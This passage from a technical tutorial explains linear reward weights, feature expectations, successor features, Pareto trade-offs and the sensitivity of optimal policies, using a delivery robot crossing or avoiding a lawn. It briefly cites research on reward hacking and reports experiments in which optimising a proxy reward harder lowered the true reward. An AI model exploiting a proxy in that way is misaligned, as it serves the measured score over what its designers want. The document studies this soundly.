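For the delivery robot, with k = 3, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 287,000 runs. This is far more than necessary for the wet lawn, where the runs differ so little that about 400 would give similar accuracy. The number is so large because the bound covers the worst case, in which a total can fall anywhere between 0 and 10. Abbeel and Ng estimated each driving style from a single trajectory of 1,200 samples. The formula is therefore more useful for seeing how the required number of runs grows than for deciding how many to make. Sampling is less reliable for rare events. If a policy causes a collision once in 10,000 runs, a few hundred runs will probably contain none, and the estimate for that feature will be zero however large its weight is.

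### Counting visits with the occupancy measure

Both of these methods require the designer to choose the features beforehand. The occupancy measure postpones that choice. It records the discounted frequency with which a policy takes each action in each state:

x(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s and aₜ = a) ]

where 1(…) is an indicator of the condition in brackets. On the dry short route the robot uses four state-action pairs, whose occupancies are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. They add up to 3.439, the total for steps. The two moves onto grass add up to 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, and the move to the door contributes 0.729. In general,

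μ(π) = Σ x(s, a) · φ̄(s, a)

where the sum runs over all state-action pairs and φ̄(s, a) is the average of the features over the possible next states.

If the designer later decides to penalise driving beside a flowerbed, she can compute the new feature's expectation from the stored occupancies without running or solving anything again. Storing occupancies takes more memory than storing feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng's grid of 16,384 cells and four actions has 65,536 state-action pairs, but only 64 feature expectations. The method is therefore best for small environments in which the features are still under discussion.

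Occupancies are also useful for combining policies. Suppose the robot tosses a coin at the start of each delivery, then takes either the short route or the path for the whole trip. Its feature expectation is the average of the two routes' totals, and this averaging determines the shape of the achievable set. Zahavy and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that a single policy that chooses randomly in each state can always have the same feature expectation as such a mixture. We can construct this policy by averaging the two policies' occupancies and, in each state, giving each action a probability proportional to its averaged occupancy.

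### Successor features and generalised policy improvement

Barreto and colleagues call ψ(s, a) the successor features of a policy, after the successor representation, an older idea that predicts how often each state will follow the present one. They use successor features for a robot that faces a series of tasks in one environment, each with different weights. After learning a policy for one task, the robot stores that policy's successor features. When given new weights, it can immediately compute the value of every stored policy in every state as ψ(s, a) · w.

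It could then pick the best stored policy and follow it throughout. Generalised policy improvement does better by choosing again in every state:

π(s) = the action a that maximises maxᵢ [ ψᵢ(s, a) · w ]

For each pair of an action and a stored policy, the robot computes the total discounted reward it would get by taking that action now and following that policy afterwards. It takes the action from the pair with the highest total, then repeats the calculation in the next state.

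Suppose a robot making a delivery reaches a wide lawn and then the familiar narrow one, with no discounting. Crossing the wide lawn takes 6 steps and 4 grass cells, and going round it takes 10 steps. Crossing the narrow lawn takes 4 steps and 2 grass cells, and going round it takes 8 steps. The robot has stored one policy from a task with no grass penalty, which crosses both lawns, and another from a task with a grass weight of −3, which goes round both. The new weight is −1.5. Crossing both lawns scores 20 − 10 − 9 = 1, and going round both scores 20 − 18 = 2, so the robot follows the second policy at the wide lawn. At the narrow lawn, crossing subtracts 4 + 3 = 7 from the score and going round subtracts 8, so it switches to the first policy. Its total is 20 − 10 − 7 = 3, which is better than either stored policy and the best possible score here.

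Barreto and colleagues prove that, with exact successor features and weights, the new policy is at least as good as every stored policy from every state. If the computed values are off by at most ε, it can fall short of the best stored policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). They also bound its distance from the optimal policy:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · ( φ_max · minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε )

Here φ_max is the largest norm that the feature vector can have at a single step, and minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance from the new weights to the nearest weights for which the robot has learned an optimal policy. The bound grows in proportion to this distance, so a robot that has solved a task with similar weights should do well on the new one.

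The bound can be very loose. For the delivery robot at γ = 0.9, φ_max is about 1.41, since one step can count towards both "steps" and either "grass" or "arrival". If the nearest old grass weight is −3 and the new one is −4, the bound on the loss is about 28, which is more than the 20 points for the whole delivery. Doubling all the weights makes the distance between old and new weights much larger, even though it leaves the best policy unchanged. The distance also depends on the units of the features. Barreto and colleagues leave open how to choose features so that nearby weights lead to similar behaviour.

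Their experiments give better evidence that the method is useful. In one, a simulated agent moved through four rooms to a goal, picking up good objects and avoiding bad ones, while the objects' values changed 250 times. Its average return was more than twice that of an earlier method for reusing policies, which had about twice the return of ordinary learning. In another, a simulated two-joint arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions also improved on the other 8, for which it had no specialised policy. The features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had already supplied the measurements that the new tasks would need.

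Whether the new policy is optimal depends on which policies the robot has stored. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) gives a method for choosing which tasks to learn in order to build a convex coverage set, which contains an optimal policy for every choice of weights under consideration. With a complete set, generalised policy improvement is optimal for any of those weights without further learning. The paper also bounds the loss when the set is incomplete.

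### When the transition probabilities change

The stored totals are averages over what happens after each action, so they are specific to one set of transition probabilities, usually called the "dynamics". Barreto and colleagues define tasks so that only the weights can vary. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which uses discounted feature expectations in work on faulty rewards, also describes shared dynamics as an assumption of the framework. Successor features therefore transfer well between designers with different priorities for the same garden, but not from one garden to another.

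A robot that overlooks this can choose the wrong route. Suppose it learned its totals on the dry lawn, and the designer now sets the grass weight to −4. From the stored totals, the robot computes 4.30 for the short route and 3.87 for the path, so it crosses the lawn. If the lawn is wet, the stored total for the short route is wrong, even though the weights are correct. The short route is then worth 3.36, which is 0.51 less than the path.

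A designer who knows the new transition probabilities can solve the recursion again. The problem is harder when a robot has learned its successor features from long experience and the designer wants to preserve some of that knowledge. *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (Abdolshah, Le and colleagues, 2021) gives an early proposal, which treats the old successor features as noisy measurements of the new ones. It combines them with measurements from the new environment using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a function from scattered measurements and estimates its own uncertainty. The designer sets the noise higher when the environments differ more, which gives the old measurements less influence.

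Abdolshah and colleagues also bound the loss from taking a policy that is optimal in one environment and using it in another. Their bound has one term for the difference in rewards and another that grows with the difference in transition probabilities, so it can be large even when the weights match. They report better results than existing methods on several benchmarks, but their approach assumes that the environments are fairly similar. A wet lawn would probably be similar enough, but a garden with a new wall across the lawn might not be, because the old totals would be wrong by a large amount in one direction, unlike random noise.

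*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) treats the transition probabilities, like the reward, as a weighted sum. One could describe the slippery lawn as a mixture of two environments, with weight 0.8 on one in which every attempt to leave a grass cell succeeds and weight 0.2 on one in which every attempt fails. If p is the list of these environment weights, the value of an action is p · τ(s, a) · w, where τ(s, a) is a table of learned numbers with a row for each basic environment and a column for each feature. The robot can then insert a new p as well as a new w.

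This is only an approximation when the environment is new. Multiplying by p corrects the probabilities for the next step, but the totals after that step still come from the environment where the robot learned them. Nikulski and colleagues therefore add terms for this mismatch to Barreto and colleagues' bound. One of these terms is small only if all the stored environments are close to the new one, because any stored policy might determine the robot's next action, even one with badly outdated totals. Nikulski and colleagues know of no earlier guarantee for successor features when both rewards and dynamics differ, although Abdolshah and colleagues' bounds already covered that case.

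The researchers tested the method on a three-by-four grid where the robot sometimes slips sideways instead of moving in the intended direction. They trained it on four combinations of slipperiness and step penalty and tested it on 620. On average it chose the optimal action in 93.6% of the states, compared with 86.7% for a standard successor-feature method with the same training. The standard method had trained with success probabilities of 0.65 and 0.95, but its value estimates were most accurate at slightly below 0.8. It had learned totals for roughly the average of its two environments rather than for either one. The test was easy in some respects, because the grid is tiny and the researchers gave the robot the correct p and w each time.

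A version of their method that trained with only one step penalty had the largest errors in its value estimates, yet still chose the optimal action in 91.3% of the states. Errors in feature totals matter only if they change which action has the highest estimated value. The delivery robot can also use its outdated totals without loss at the original grass weight of −3, because the wet short route is still worth more than the path.

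Sometimes an environment changes gradually. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (Chua, Precup and Richards, 2026) studies cases such as a floor whose slipperiness drifts or a simulated body whose mass varies over time. The robot cannot observe the drifting quantity, so it keeps relearning its successor features in several linked copies. The fast copies follow recent experience, and the slow ones pull them back towards what the robot learned earlier. In the paper's experiments, methods that preserved old knowledge did better than methods that reset parts of the network to help it learn afresh, and stabilising successor features worked better than stabilising the values directly. One likely reason is that the drift often returned to earlier conditions, which made the old totals useful again.

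## Finding the behaviour that a set of weights selects

The achievable set contains every feature expectation that some policy can produce in the environment. Because the value of a policy is w · μ(π), planning is a search for the point in that set with the highest weighted sum.

Suppose the delivery robot now has a third option, a middle route with 7 steps and 1 grass cell. Each step still subtracts 1 point, and each grass cell subtracts g points, so g = 3 gives the original weights. There is no discounting, and every route earns the same 20 points for arrival, so the robot takes the route that loses the fewest points.

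| Route | Steps | Grass cells | Cost | g = 1 | g = 2 | g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 4 | 2 | 4 + 2g | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Middle route | 7 | 1 | 7 + g | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Path | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The short route is best when g is below 2, and the path is best when g is above 2. The middle route is never best, because it would need g above 3 to beat the short route and g below 1 to beat the path. Yet neither of the other routes is better on both grass and steps, since the short route crosses more grass and the path takes more steps.

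### Planning as a linear programme

With three routes, we can compare the costs by hand. In a larger environment the usual method is dynamic programming, which works backwards like the recursion for feature totals, but takes the best action in each state instead of the action of a given policy:

V*(s) = maxₐ E[ w · φ(s, a, s') + γV*(s') ]

V*(s) is the highest expected score that the robot can get from state s onwards. Computing V* gives an optimal policy for one set of weights, but the designer learns little from it about how the optimum depends on the weights. That dependence is easier to see when the same problem is written as a linear programme, which maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities.

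The unknowns are the occupancies x(s, a). In the form that Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) use in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, the problem is to maximise

Σ x(s, a) · [w · φ̄(s, a)]

subject to x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action and, for every state s',

Σₐ x(s', a) = ρ(s') + γ Σ x(s, a) · P(s' | s, a)

Here φ̄(s, a) is again the average of the features over the possible next states, ρ(s') is the probability of starting in s', and P(s' | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s' after action a. The equations are flow constraints. The left side is how often the robot acts in s', and the right side is how often it starts or arrives there, with arrivals discounted by one step. Without these constraints, a solution to the programme could include the reward for entering the door without any of the steps that lead there.

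For the three routes, the flow constraints imply that the robot makes every move on a route as often as it makes the first one. The only remaining unknowns are the probabilities x₁, x₂ and x₃ of setting out on the short route, the middle route and the path, which cannot be negative and must add up to 1. At g = 3, the programme maximises 10x₁ + 10x₂ + 12x₃, so the solution is x₃ = 1.

The designer again turns a solution into a policy by giving each action a probability proportional to its occupancy. Wu and colleagues point out that any action is consistent with the solution in states with no occupancy. The robot could therefore act badly if someone pushes it off its route into one of these states. Dynamic programming over all states avoids this problem because it finds a sensible action for every state.

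### Why a deterministic policy is enough

A grid with 30 cells and four actions has 4³⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10¹⁸, but the linear programme has only 120 unknowns and 30 flow constraints. The programme can be this small because of the shape of the achievable set.

The robot can choose between two policies at random before setting out, so the achievable set contains the line segment between any two of its points and is therefore convex. In a finite environment it is also a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, provided that discounting or a limit on episode length keeps the totals finite. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) states that the achievable occupancies are exactly the weighted averages of the deterministic policies' occupancies. Feature expectations are linear functions of occupancies, so the same is true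 of them.

It follows that some deterministic policy is always optimal. A random policy's score is an average of the scores of deterministic policies, so it can equal but not exceed the highest of them. Geometrically, a linear objective always reaches its maximum at a corner, and if two neighbouring corners tie for the maximum, every point on the edge between them is optimal too.

Every corner comes from a deterministic policy, but many deterministic policies give interior points. A policy that makes the robot walk in a circle before following the path is one example.

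Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, also describe the edges of the occupancy polytope. They study tasks that continue indefinitely, average the costs over time, and assume that no policy can trap the robot in one of several separate parts of the environment. In this setting, neighbouring corners of the polytope belong to policies that differ in a single state, and randomising between the two policies' actions in that state produces every point on the edge between the corners.

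Suppose the robot starts a new delivery as soon as it finishes the last one, and the designer wants it to spend half its time on the short route and half on the path. Because the path takes twice as long, the robot must choose the short route more often. Luo and Pappas's formula gives the short route a probability of 2/3. On average, three deliveries then include two short trips, which take 8 steps in total, and one trip along the path, which also takes 8.

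### Cones of weights

A corner μ is optimal for the weights w if w · μ ≥ w · μ' for every other corner μ'. These inequalities are linear in w, so if two sets of weights satisfy them all, their sum does too, as does any positive multiple of either. The weights that select a given corner therefore form a cone, a wedge that spreads out from zero.

The collection of cones is called the normal fan, a term Hidajat (2026) uses in *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces*. The optimal behaviour doesn't change while the weights stay inside one cone, however far they move. For the delivery robot, raising g from 2.1 to 200 has no effect, but raising it from 1.9 to 2.1 moves the robot from the lawn to the path. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives a simpler example, in which the reward is c times the robot's position on a line. The robot should go right for every positive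 c and left for every negative one.

The best score changes gradually with g, even though the behaviour changes abruptly. The score is 20 − (4 + 2g) up to g = 2 and stays at 12 from there on, so only its slope changes suddenly. A designer who watches only the score could easily miss the change of route.

Just past a boundary, a robot that keeps its old behaviour loses little, but how quickly the loss grows depends on the environment. At g = 2.1, the short route has a total penalty of 8.2 and the path 8, so staying on the short route gives a regret of 0.2. If the lawn instead has 50 grass cells and the path round it is 100 steps longer than the route across, the switching point is still g = 2, but a robot that crosses the lawn at g = 2.1 has a regret of 5. Hidajat proves more generally that, for episodes of H steps, the same change to a single entry of the reward can produce regrets that differ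 by a factor of H − 1 in two different environments.

A designer also has a reason to choose weights away from the boundaries of the cones. Wu and colleagues study how one agent can influence another by adding rewards at chosen places, as when a network defender uses decoys to mislead an attacker. If the added reward creates a tie, the result depends on how the other agent breaks it. They therefore look for rewards in the interior of the region that produces the desired behaviour, which also protects against small errors about what the other agent wants. Such rewards exist if the designer could get the best result without using her whole budget of added reward when ties are broken in her favour. A designer who wants the delivery robot on the path but may not set g above 2 has no such margin.

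The middle route also has a cone, but no designer who wants fewer steps will choose weights from it, because they all reward both steps and grass cells. If the robot had only these three routes, the achievable set would be a triangle with the middle route at one corner. With weights of +1 for a step and +2 for a grass cell, the middle route scores 9 and the others score 8, not counting arrival.

### Keeping the right first actions open

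Sometimes a robot must give up options before anyone has set the weights. For example, a warehouse operator may have to reserve loading bays before knowing whether the customer cares more about speed or fuel. Yang (2026), in *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning*, asks which first actions must stay available so that the robot can still earn as much reward as it could with all of them, under any linear weights. The work is a recent preprint, so its proofs have had little outside scrutiny.

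In Yang's model, the robot keeps a "menu" of first actions, learns the weights, picks an action from the menu and then plans freely. The main theorem is that the robot can still get the optimal reward for all weights if and only if the continuations of the menu's actions together reach every corner of the achievable set. If a corner is missing, the robot gets less reward under the weights for which only that corner is optimal. Points that are not corners can be given up because, for any weights, some corner is at least as good.

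One of Yang's examples has four loading bays and two features:

| Bay | Feature totals it can reach |
|---|---|
| a | (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 2) |
| b | (0, 2), (2, 2) |
| c | (0, 0), (0, 2) |
| d | (2, 0), (2, 2) |

The corners of the achievable set are (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). No single bay reaches all four, but a and b together do, as do c and d together. Losing (1, 2) does no harm because it lies on the edge between (0, 2) and (2, 2).

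Yang allows weights of either sign, so if the delivery robot had only its three routes, and each began with a different action, all three actions would have to stay available. But if the designer knows she will penalise both steps and grass, she can safely rule out the middle route.

Checking a menu is hard because a small map can have a huge number of corners. If a robot makes 40 yes-or-no choices in a row and each one affects a different feature, there are 2⁴⁰ corners, or about a trillion. Yang proves that checking is coNP-complete, even with only two first actions. One route is always enough to prove that a bad menu is bad, if its totals match neither an entry on the menu nor an average of entries, and a linear programme can verify this quickly. There may be no comparably short proof that a menu is good, and computer scientists generally believe that no fast method settles every case.

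Testing a menu at only a few extreme weights can miss a failure. In another of Yang's examples, the possible totals are (0, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 2), and the menu keeps only the first two outcomes. It includes a best outcome for all four combinations of weights of +1 and −1, but under the weights (1, 0) the missing outcome scores 1 and the others score 0. When each step adds at most one unit of one feature, checking a menu takes polynomial time for any fixed number of features, though finding the smallest safe menu remains hard for two or more.

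### Compromises that no weights select

A trade-off is Pareto-optimal if no alternative is at least as good on every feature and better on one. Among the three single routes, the middle route is Pareto-optimal, but no penalty g selects it. A fair coin toss between the short route and the path averages 6 steps and 1 grass cell, so its average total penalty is one lower than the middle route's at every g. The coin toss's penalty is the average of the total penalties of the short route and the path, so at least one of those routes must have a lower total penalty than the middle route.

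If the middle route took only 5 steps, it would beat the coin toss and be the best route whenever g is between 1 and 3. At exactly 6 steps, it would tie with both other routes at g = 2 and lose at every other value of g. A compromise therefore has to do better than a mixture of the extremes before any weights select it alone. *The Operable Pareto Front* (2026), a paper on scheduling computation for drones, where all-or-nothing choices create such gaps, gives a short general proof.

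If a compromise lies in a gap like this, no value of g selects it, so a designer who sees the robot switch between two extremes won't find it by trying more closely spaced values.

Such gaps are common in simulated route planning. In *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023) planned routes that trade length against closeness to obstacles. A robot can often pass between two obstacles or go round both, which makes the set of available trade-offs non-convex. On one map with 1,000 points, 200 random sets of weights produced 11 distinct routes with a weighted sum and 40 with a rule that can select any Pareto-optimal route. In *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search*, Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tried 2,000 random sets of weights on another map and found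 15 distinct routes with the weighted sum and 69 with the other rule.

These counts probably overstate what a designer loses, because many of the extra routes differ only slightly. Both papers also measure coverage, the share of all conceivable trade-offs that are worse than at least one of the routes found. In Kalavadia and colleagues' test, the extra routes raised coverage only from 0.68 to 0.77, and with a third feature from 0.77 to 0.79. But the weighted sum had missed every route between the obstacles, which would matter more than coverage to a designer who wanted one of those routes.

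### Ways to get the compromise, and what they cost

The designer can toss the coin herself. This gives 6 steps and 1 grass cell on average, which is better than the middle route, and needs no new planning. However, no single delivery is a compromise, and half of the deliveries still enter two grass cells. The weights alone will not reliably produce the mixture, because its average reward can at best tie with that of the pure routes.

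Whether random policies are allowed also explains why two papers appear to disagree about linear weights. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) allows random policies, which makes the achievable set convex, and relies on linear weights to find every Pareto-optimal trade-off. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives an example where linear weights miss some of these trade-offs, but the example allows only deterministic choices.

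Another way is to score a route by its worst weighted feature instead of the sum. If a step counts 1 and a grass cell counts 5, the short route scores max(4, 10) = 10, the middle route max(7, 5) = 7, and the path 8. The middle route has the lowest score, as it does for any grass weight between 3.5 and 8. Wilde and colleagues show that this weighted maximum can select every Pareto-optimal route. They add a tiny multiple of the plain sum to break ties, because the maximum ignores every feature except the worst, so removing the grass cell from the middle route would not improve its score.

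With a weighted maximum, the weights are no longer exchange rates. Dynamic programming assumes that the best way to finish a route doesn't depend on how the robot reached its current position. A weighted maximum breaks this assumption, because a robot that has already crossed a lot of grass should avoid more of it, while one that has taken many steps should keep the rest of its route short. Finding the best route on a graph is NP-hard with a weighted maximum, but takes polynomial time with a weighted sum.

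Kalavadia and colleagues reduce the search time by repeatedly cutting out a section of the route and reconnecting the ends with an ordinary weighted-sum search under different weights. This often works because a gap in the trade-offs for the whole route may not exist in those for a section. For a simulated robot arm in a kitchen, their method took 2.7 seconds on average, compared with 1,048 for an exact search, and its routes were about 1% worse. They also prove that using the plain sum with the same weights gives a worst feature value at most n times the best possible, where n is the number of features.

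The weighted-maximum rule has further drawbacks in reinforcement learning. Many versions measure how far each feature falls short of an ideal value. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of test problems for learning trade-offs, notes that this ideal is not known in advance, so a learning program has to keep estimating it. In the experiments in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), the weighted maximum found more of the trade-offs than the weighted sum but still missed some, partly because the program lost solutions it had found earlier in training.

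Constraints are often closer to what the designer means. She could ask for the fewest steps subject to an average of at most one grass cell per delivery. This adds one inequality to the linear programme, which remains linear (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025, *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*). The solution here is the coin toss rather than the middle route, because the coin toss meets the limit with 6 steps instead of 7. To get the middle route, she has to impose the limit on every delivery. This makes the state space larger, since the state must then record whether the robot has already entered a grass cell.

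*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a constrained task in which no linear combination of the rewards produces the optimal policy. Its solution is to vary the penalties while the robot works and include their current values in the state. In the delivery example, g could rise by 0.1 after a delivery that crosses two grass cells and fall by 0.1 after one that crosses none. If g started at 1.95, the robot would cross the lawn, take the path when g reached 2.05, and keep alternating between the two routes. The average number of grass cells per delivery would then meet the limit.

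A record of earlier grass cells would also let the designer return to a linear reward with better features. If the penalty is 0.5 for the first grass cell and 5 for every later one, the total penalty is 9.5 for the short route, 7.5 for the middle route and 8 for the path.

The middle route makes sense only for a designer who cares about individual deliveries rather than averages. Luo and Pappas prove that if a score depends only on the average costs and gets worse whenever one of them rises, its optimum is Pareto-optimal among all policies, including random ones. The coin toss is better than the middle route on average, so no such score can favour the middle route. If applied to averages, even the weighted maximum with a grass weight of 5 would choose a mixture, with the short route on about 57% of deliveries.

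### Softened choice

So far the robot has always taken the best route, however small its lead. A softened rule instead gives every trajectory a probability that increases with its score:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(w · Φ(ξ))

The symbol ∝ means that we divide the right-hand side by its sum over all trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to 1. When the short route and the path are the only options, the rule compares with exact optimisation as follows.

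| Grass penalty g | Lead of the path | Path, exact choice | Path, softened choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0% | 12% |
| 1.9 | −0.2 | 0% | 45% |
| 2 | 0 | Tie | 50% |
| 2.1 | 0.2 | 100% | 55% |
| 3 | 2 | 100% | 88% |
| 4 | 4 | 100% | 98% |

At a lead of 2, the path's probability is e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. Crossing the boundary at g = 2 now changes the robot's behaviour only slightly.

This is also the maximum-entropy rule, which gives the probability distribution with the highest sum of average score and entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. In a random environment the robot can choose only its actions, not the whole trajectory, so the usual version adds an entropy bonus to the reward in each state. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), an analysis written with language models in mind, explains that this bonus produces a unique optimal policy, and that a small change in the reward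 changes the policy by at most a proportional amount.

The scale of the weights now matters. Doubling them all leaves the best route unchanged, but it raises the path's lead from 2 to 4 and its share from 88% to 98%. Researchers often divide the score by a "temperature" to control this effect without changing the weights. As the temperature falls towards zero, the rule approaches exact optimisation.

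How often the robot takes each route also depends on which other routes are available. If the middle route is available at g = 3, it scores 10, the same as the short route, and the path's share falls from 88% to 79%. With weights of this scale, the robot takes the middle route on at most 16% of deliveries, whatever the value of g, so softening doesn't give the designer a way to select the compromise.

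A softened robot also takes worse routes by design. With two routes and g = 3, it loses about 0.24 points per delivery on average. This loss isn't worthwhile if the weights are right, but it may be if they are wrong. Karwowski and colleagues trained policies on proxy rewards in small simulated environments while gradually reducing the softening. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward at some point began to fall as they optimised the proxy harder. In those cases, a softer policy earned more true reward than the policy that exactly maximised the proxy.

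## Predicting how the optimal behaviour changes with the environment

The delivery robot's weights are −1 for each step, −3 for each grass cell and +20 for arrival. On the original map, the path scores 12 and the shorter route across the lawn scores 10, so the robot takes the path. If we keep the weights fixed and change one detail of the problem at a time, we can calculate when the robot switches to the lawn.

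### One change at a time

In the table, the lead is the better option's score minus the other's. The switching point is the value at which the preferred route changes. Only the row with a discount factor of 0.9 uses discounting.

| Change | Short route | Path | Best option | Lead | Switching point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12 | Path | 2 | – |
| Path takes 12 steps | 10 | 8 | Short route | 2 | 10 steps |
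| 3 of the 8 path steps fail half the time | 10 | 9 | Short route | 1 | Failure probability of 0.4 |
| Robot starts 3 steps along the 12-step path | 7 | 11 | Path | 4 | 1 step along |
| Time limit of 7 steps | 10 | −7 | Short route | 17 | Between 7 and 8 steps |
| Discount factor of 0.9 | 6.011 | 3.871 | Short route | 2.14 | γ of about 0.965 |
| 2 more steps on both routes | 8 | 10 | Path | 2 | None |

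A change in layout alters the number of steps or grass cells on a route. If a new fence lengthens the path to 12 steps, its score drops by 4 points and the robot crosses the lawn. The two routes tie when the path takes 10 steps, because its six extra steps lose as many points as two grass cells. If the lawn is also one cell wider, the short route takes 5 steps, enters 3 grass cells and scores 6, so the routes tie when the path takes 14 steps instead of 10.

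A change in dynamics can have the same effect even when the map looks identical. Suppose three of the path's steps cross loose gravel, where each attempt to move fails with probability p and leaves the robot where it was. Each of these steps takes 1/(1 − p) attempts on average, so the path scores 20 − 5 − 3/(1 − p). At p = 0.5 it takes 11 steps on average and scores 9. The tie comes at p = 0.4. The score falls faster as p increases. Raising p from 0 to 0.4 lowers the score by 2 points, and raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers it by another 10.

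The optimal route depends on where the robot starts, because only the steps still ahead affect its score. On the map with the 12-step path, a robot at the usual start crosses the lawn. A robot that starts 3 steps along the path has 9 steps left and scores 11 by continuing. Going back and crossing the lawn would take 7 steps and 2 grass cells, for a score of 7. Here the route changes but the optimal policy doesn't, because a policy gives an action for every state. Someone who sees the two robots take different routes therefore can't conclude that they have different weights.

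A time limit can make a route too long to finish. With only 7 steps available, a robot that takes the path stops one step short of the door and scores −7. The arrival weight, which cancelled out when both routes reached the door, now affects the choice. If arrival were worth less than 3 points, the robot would do better to stay off the grass and never arrive. The best action also depends on the time remaining. At the fork, the robot should take the path if it has 8 steps left and cross the lawn if it has 7.

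The discount factor is part of the objective, but its effect depends on the distances in the map. At γ = 0.9, arrival is worth 14.6 points by the short route across the lawn and 9.6 by the path, which takes longer. The robot prefers the lawn because of this 5-point difference, which also depends on the arrival weight. If that weight were +11 instead of +20, the robot would take the path even at γ = 0.9.

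Without discounting, adding two steps to both routes lowers both scores by 2 and doesn't change which route is better. With discounting, the position of the extra steps also matters. If they come before the fork, they delay everything after it equally, and the ranking stays the same at any γ. If they come after the routes have rejoined, the ranking can change. At γ = 0.96, the short route leads by 0.22, but when the door is two steps further down a shared corridor, the path leads by 0.24. The short route still arrives four steps sooner, but this is worth less when the arrival is further away, while the grass penalties come as early as before.

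### How the environment changes the achievable set

The lead of the path over the short route is the weighted difference between their feature expectations:

lead = w · (μ_path − μ_short)

On the original map, the difference is (8, 0, 1) − (4, 2, 1) = (4, −2, 0), so the lead is −4 + 6 = 2. Lengthening the 8-step path to 12 steps changes the difference to (8, −2, 0) and the lead to −2. Adding two steps to both routes changes each route's feature expectations but not the difference between them.

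A new environment moves the points of the achievable set but leaves the weights unchanged. The same policy remains optimal if every point moves by the same amount. If some points move more than others, the set changes shape, and the weights may now fall in the cone of a different corner, which makes a different policy optimal.

A change in the environment can also make new routes possible. Suppose a gardener opens a gate that gives the robot a route of 5 steps with no grass. This route scores 15, so the robot takes it, although the scores of the two old routes haven't changed. Anyone who predicts the robot's behaviour by rescoring only the old routes will miss this change, so the robot has to plan again on the new map.

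### Changes in combination

Each switching point in the table assumes that only one detail of the environment changes. Suppose rain makes both the gravel and the lawn slippery, so that each attempt to leave a grass cell also fails with probability p. The path still scores 15 − 3/(1 − p), but the short route now scores 12 − 2/(1 − p). These scores are equal at p = 2/3 rather than 0.4. At p = 0.5 the path scores 9 and the short route 8, so the robot stays on the path, whereas it would cross the lawn if only the gravel were slippery.

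Two changes together can also switch the behaviour when neither would alone. A time limit of 10 steps has no effect on the original map, since both routes take fewer. Gravel with a failure probability of 0.3 lowers the path's score to 10.7, which is still better than the lawn's 10. With both changes, the robot reaches the door in time on only 84% of its trips along the path, so the path's average score falls to 7.7 and the robot should cross the lawn.

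When several quantities are uncertain, a designer therefore needs a boundary in the space of their values instead of a list of switching points. Researchers in formal verification, who prove properties of systems mathematically, study a closely related problem. The survey *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022) describes methods for dividing a range of unknown transition probabilities into a region where a requirement holds and a region where it fails. A typical requirement is that the robot reaches its target with at least a certain probability. An approximate division leaves some of the range undecided.

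According to the survey, the problem is complex because one parameter can appear in several transitions and parameters can depend on each other, as with the rain. These methods check whether a requirement holds, not which policy is best. But a designer can find the boundary between two given policies in a similar way, by calculating where the difference between their values changes sign.

### Small changes and abrupt switches

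When the failure probability on the gravel rises from 0.39 to 0.41, the path's score falls from 10.08 to 9.92. The best available score falls only from 10.08 to 10, but the robot goes from entering no grass cells to entering two.

The same happened when the grass penalty passed 2, and for the same reason. Each policy's score changes gradually, so the highest score does too, but the robot has to choose one route or the other.

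*The Policy Cliff* proves a general version of this for changes in the reward. If no reward changes by more than δ, the optimal value of an action (the value of taking it and then behaving optimally) changes by at most δ/(1 − γ), so an action that is clearly worse than the best cannot become optimal after a tiny change. But when a finite number of actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make any one of them the only best choice. The proof does not cover changes in the environment, but the same reasoning applies to transition probabilities when there are finitely many states and actions and γ is below 1, because each policy's value then changes gradually with those probabilities.

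A designer also can't foresee a switch by measuring how fast the best score changes. *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model* (2019) calculates how a change in transition probabilities initially affects the best score, using only the strategies that were optimal before the change. When the gravel is dry and firm, only the path is optimal, so the calculation leaves out the short route. The path's score starts to fall at 3 points per unit of failure probability, so an increase of 0.01 lowers it by about 0.03 points.

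At p = 0.4 both routes are optimal. Raising p from there leaves the best score at 10, while lowering p increases it at a rate of about 8 points per unit of p. According to the paper, finding one optimal strategy is usually easy, but finding all of them or showing that there is only one takes more work. A standard planner will therefore return one route without indicating to the designer that another is just as good.

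### The lead as a measure of stability

If a change in the environment moves each option's score by at most e, the best option can lose e while a rival gains e. The best option therefore stays best if its lead is greater than 2e. On the original map, the path leads by 2 points, so it stays best if each route's score moves by less than 1 point. If only the path's score changes, it can fall by any amount less than 2 points and the path will still be best.

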